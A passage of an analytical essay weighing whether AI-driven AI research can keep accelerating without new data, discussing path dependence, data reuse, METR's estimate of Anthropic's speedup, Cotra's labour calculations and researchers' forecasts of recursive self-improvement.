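Bradley also replies to Rein that inventing the algorithm takes new data, even if the finished algorithm doesn't. AI research is path-dependent because researchers find out what works by testing ideas on the models they have, and those models depend on the data they were trained on. A laboratory that stopped collecting data might never build the models on which the next good idea would work.

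Reinforcement learning, for example, started working for language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to get some answers right by themselves, according to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Ho similarly thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. Someone could have tried it in 2019, seen it fail and reasonably given up.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory that can't make its training runs larger might therefore keep choosing methods that suit its present models and miss those that would work better in larger ones.

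The Transformer gives some support to the view that better algorithms can be found without new data. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. According to Patel, many researchers already knew before 2017 that attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, could pass information across long sequences. If Douglas is right, they didn't need a new kind of data, and more researchers, or more persistent ones, could have invented the Transformer sooner.

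Davidson replies to Bradley that experiments can reuse the same data. But if the laboratory tests enough algorithms on the same questions, some will score well by luck.

This problem is fairly small. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and every algorithm produces a model that gets half of them right on average. Chance typically moves a score by about half a percentage point. The luckiest of 1,000 such algorithms would score about 1.6 points too high, and the luckiest of a million about 2.4 points too high. So a laboratory that ran a thousand times as many experiments would have to allow for only about 0.8 points more luck.

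Test results can mislead researchers more than this if they repeatedly adjust their algorithms to suit the test. But the laboratory could hold back other parts of its archive and check the winning algorithms on them at the end. Reusing data therefore looks like a good answer to the claim that running more experiments requires more data.

This answer is weaker against path dependence. A thousand experiments with GPT-2 would not have shown how well reasoning training works on a much better model. An isolated laboratory would have to use better algorithms and synthetic data alone to make each generation of models good enough for the next idea's value to show. That's plausible in mathematics and programming, where models can already generate and check their own practice. It's more doubtful for a method that helps only once a model has learned a lot about some poorly recorded kind of work. Davidson's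 paradigm tax would also apply to new inventions.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, asks how far the Transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the two are very different, researchers might steadily improve the current recipe without getting much closer to the best learner.

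### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent evidence on whether the feedback loop has started. METR used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8).

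The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica notes. It's less sure about the start of the acceleration in late 2025, when causes other than AI probably played a larger part.

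The published findings don't establish whether a lack of data was slowing Anthropic's progress. METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next AI.) According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help its competitors, which might well include how it gets and makes its data.

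Other figures show AI doing much more of the work. Anthropic says that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures measure how much AI the companies use, so they are weaker evidence about results than METR's figures, though Patel cites both as evidence of a dramatic speedup.

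Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes like this:

1. A model's overall ability depends on training compute and on software. If compute grows at its usual rate, software progress has to be roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
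2. Researchers need chips as well as time. If the two are about equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is larger still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. The second step uses an exponent of zero in the substitution formula. With an exponent of −1 for labour and computing power, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of software progress. So if Cotra's upper figure of a threefold increase is right, and AI labour caused most of it, labour can replace computing power more easily than an exponent of −1 implies. The same inference doesn't work for data, because Anthropic's supply of new data wasn't fixed.

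Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that neither chips nor data will limit progress more as labour grows. The gap between exponents of 0 and −0.2 shows how far off the extrapolation could be, even if all measurements so far are accurate.

OpenAI has published a second kind of evidence, a measure of how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, could predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pre-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

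If shortages of text were already a severe limit on pre-training, we might not expect such a sudden improvement. But the graph doesn't show what caused it, and the new models could have been trained with more computing power, better code or both. Programming data are also unusually plentiful, so the result may not carry over to prediction in other subjects.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements people had found in the meantime, and then caught up on scale. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks any more exciting theory has to improve on it.

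### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn made them much less useful than people expected. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

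Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics and the evidence that AI was speeding up research, not because anyone had solved the data problem. He still says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks that broader abilities would follow.

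Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel was hiding the hard part. Before AI researchers can improve a score, somebody has to define one they can't cheat, which Wu says takes data and environments. She thinks turning fuzzy aims into reliable measures is "most of the game" of building human-level AI.

Patel replies that some good measures already exist. For example, it is easy to check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and pre-training is meant to improve exactly that. Like Davidson, he points to the Transformer's success beyond the task it was invented for. He adds that reasoning methods, first tested on mathematics and simple programs, proved just as widely useful.

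This is a good reply about finding better pre-training methods, but it doesn't fully answer Wu, or Reed's similar doubt about isolated laboratories, because predicting text well isn't the same as learning a job from a few examples. The two famous successes also came from companies that could soon try their methods on new kinds of data.

Some researchers who work on these systems can imagine the loop stalling. In the September debate that Patel hosted, Millidge described a future in which AI is superb at everything people turn into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap between simulation and reality blocks progress on everything else. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already carries over somewhat to other tasks.

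John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, thinks progress could keep being limited by whatever models do worst, such as judgement or checking their own work. Even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. A shortage of data about good judgement would slow the whole process in this way, even if coding data were plentiful.

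Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback loop more directly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes a "software-only singularity" in which computing power and non-synthetic data both stay roughly fixed, which is nearly the same as Rein's condition. AI would have to use these resources so much more efficiently that it kept improving over many orders of magnitude, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months.

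Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These estimates reflect a lack of evidence strong enough to justify more confidence, rather than a particular barrier Erdil has found. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, mainly because of limits on computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil, puts the chance above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research. That would follow if r_D is high and the search for a better learner needs only experiments inside the laboratory. The faster progress at Anthropic isn't enough to support his expectation, because a company can quickly improve its models' scores without reducing the amount of data they need to learn something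 new.
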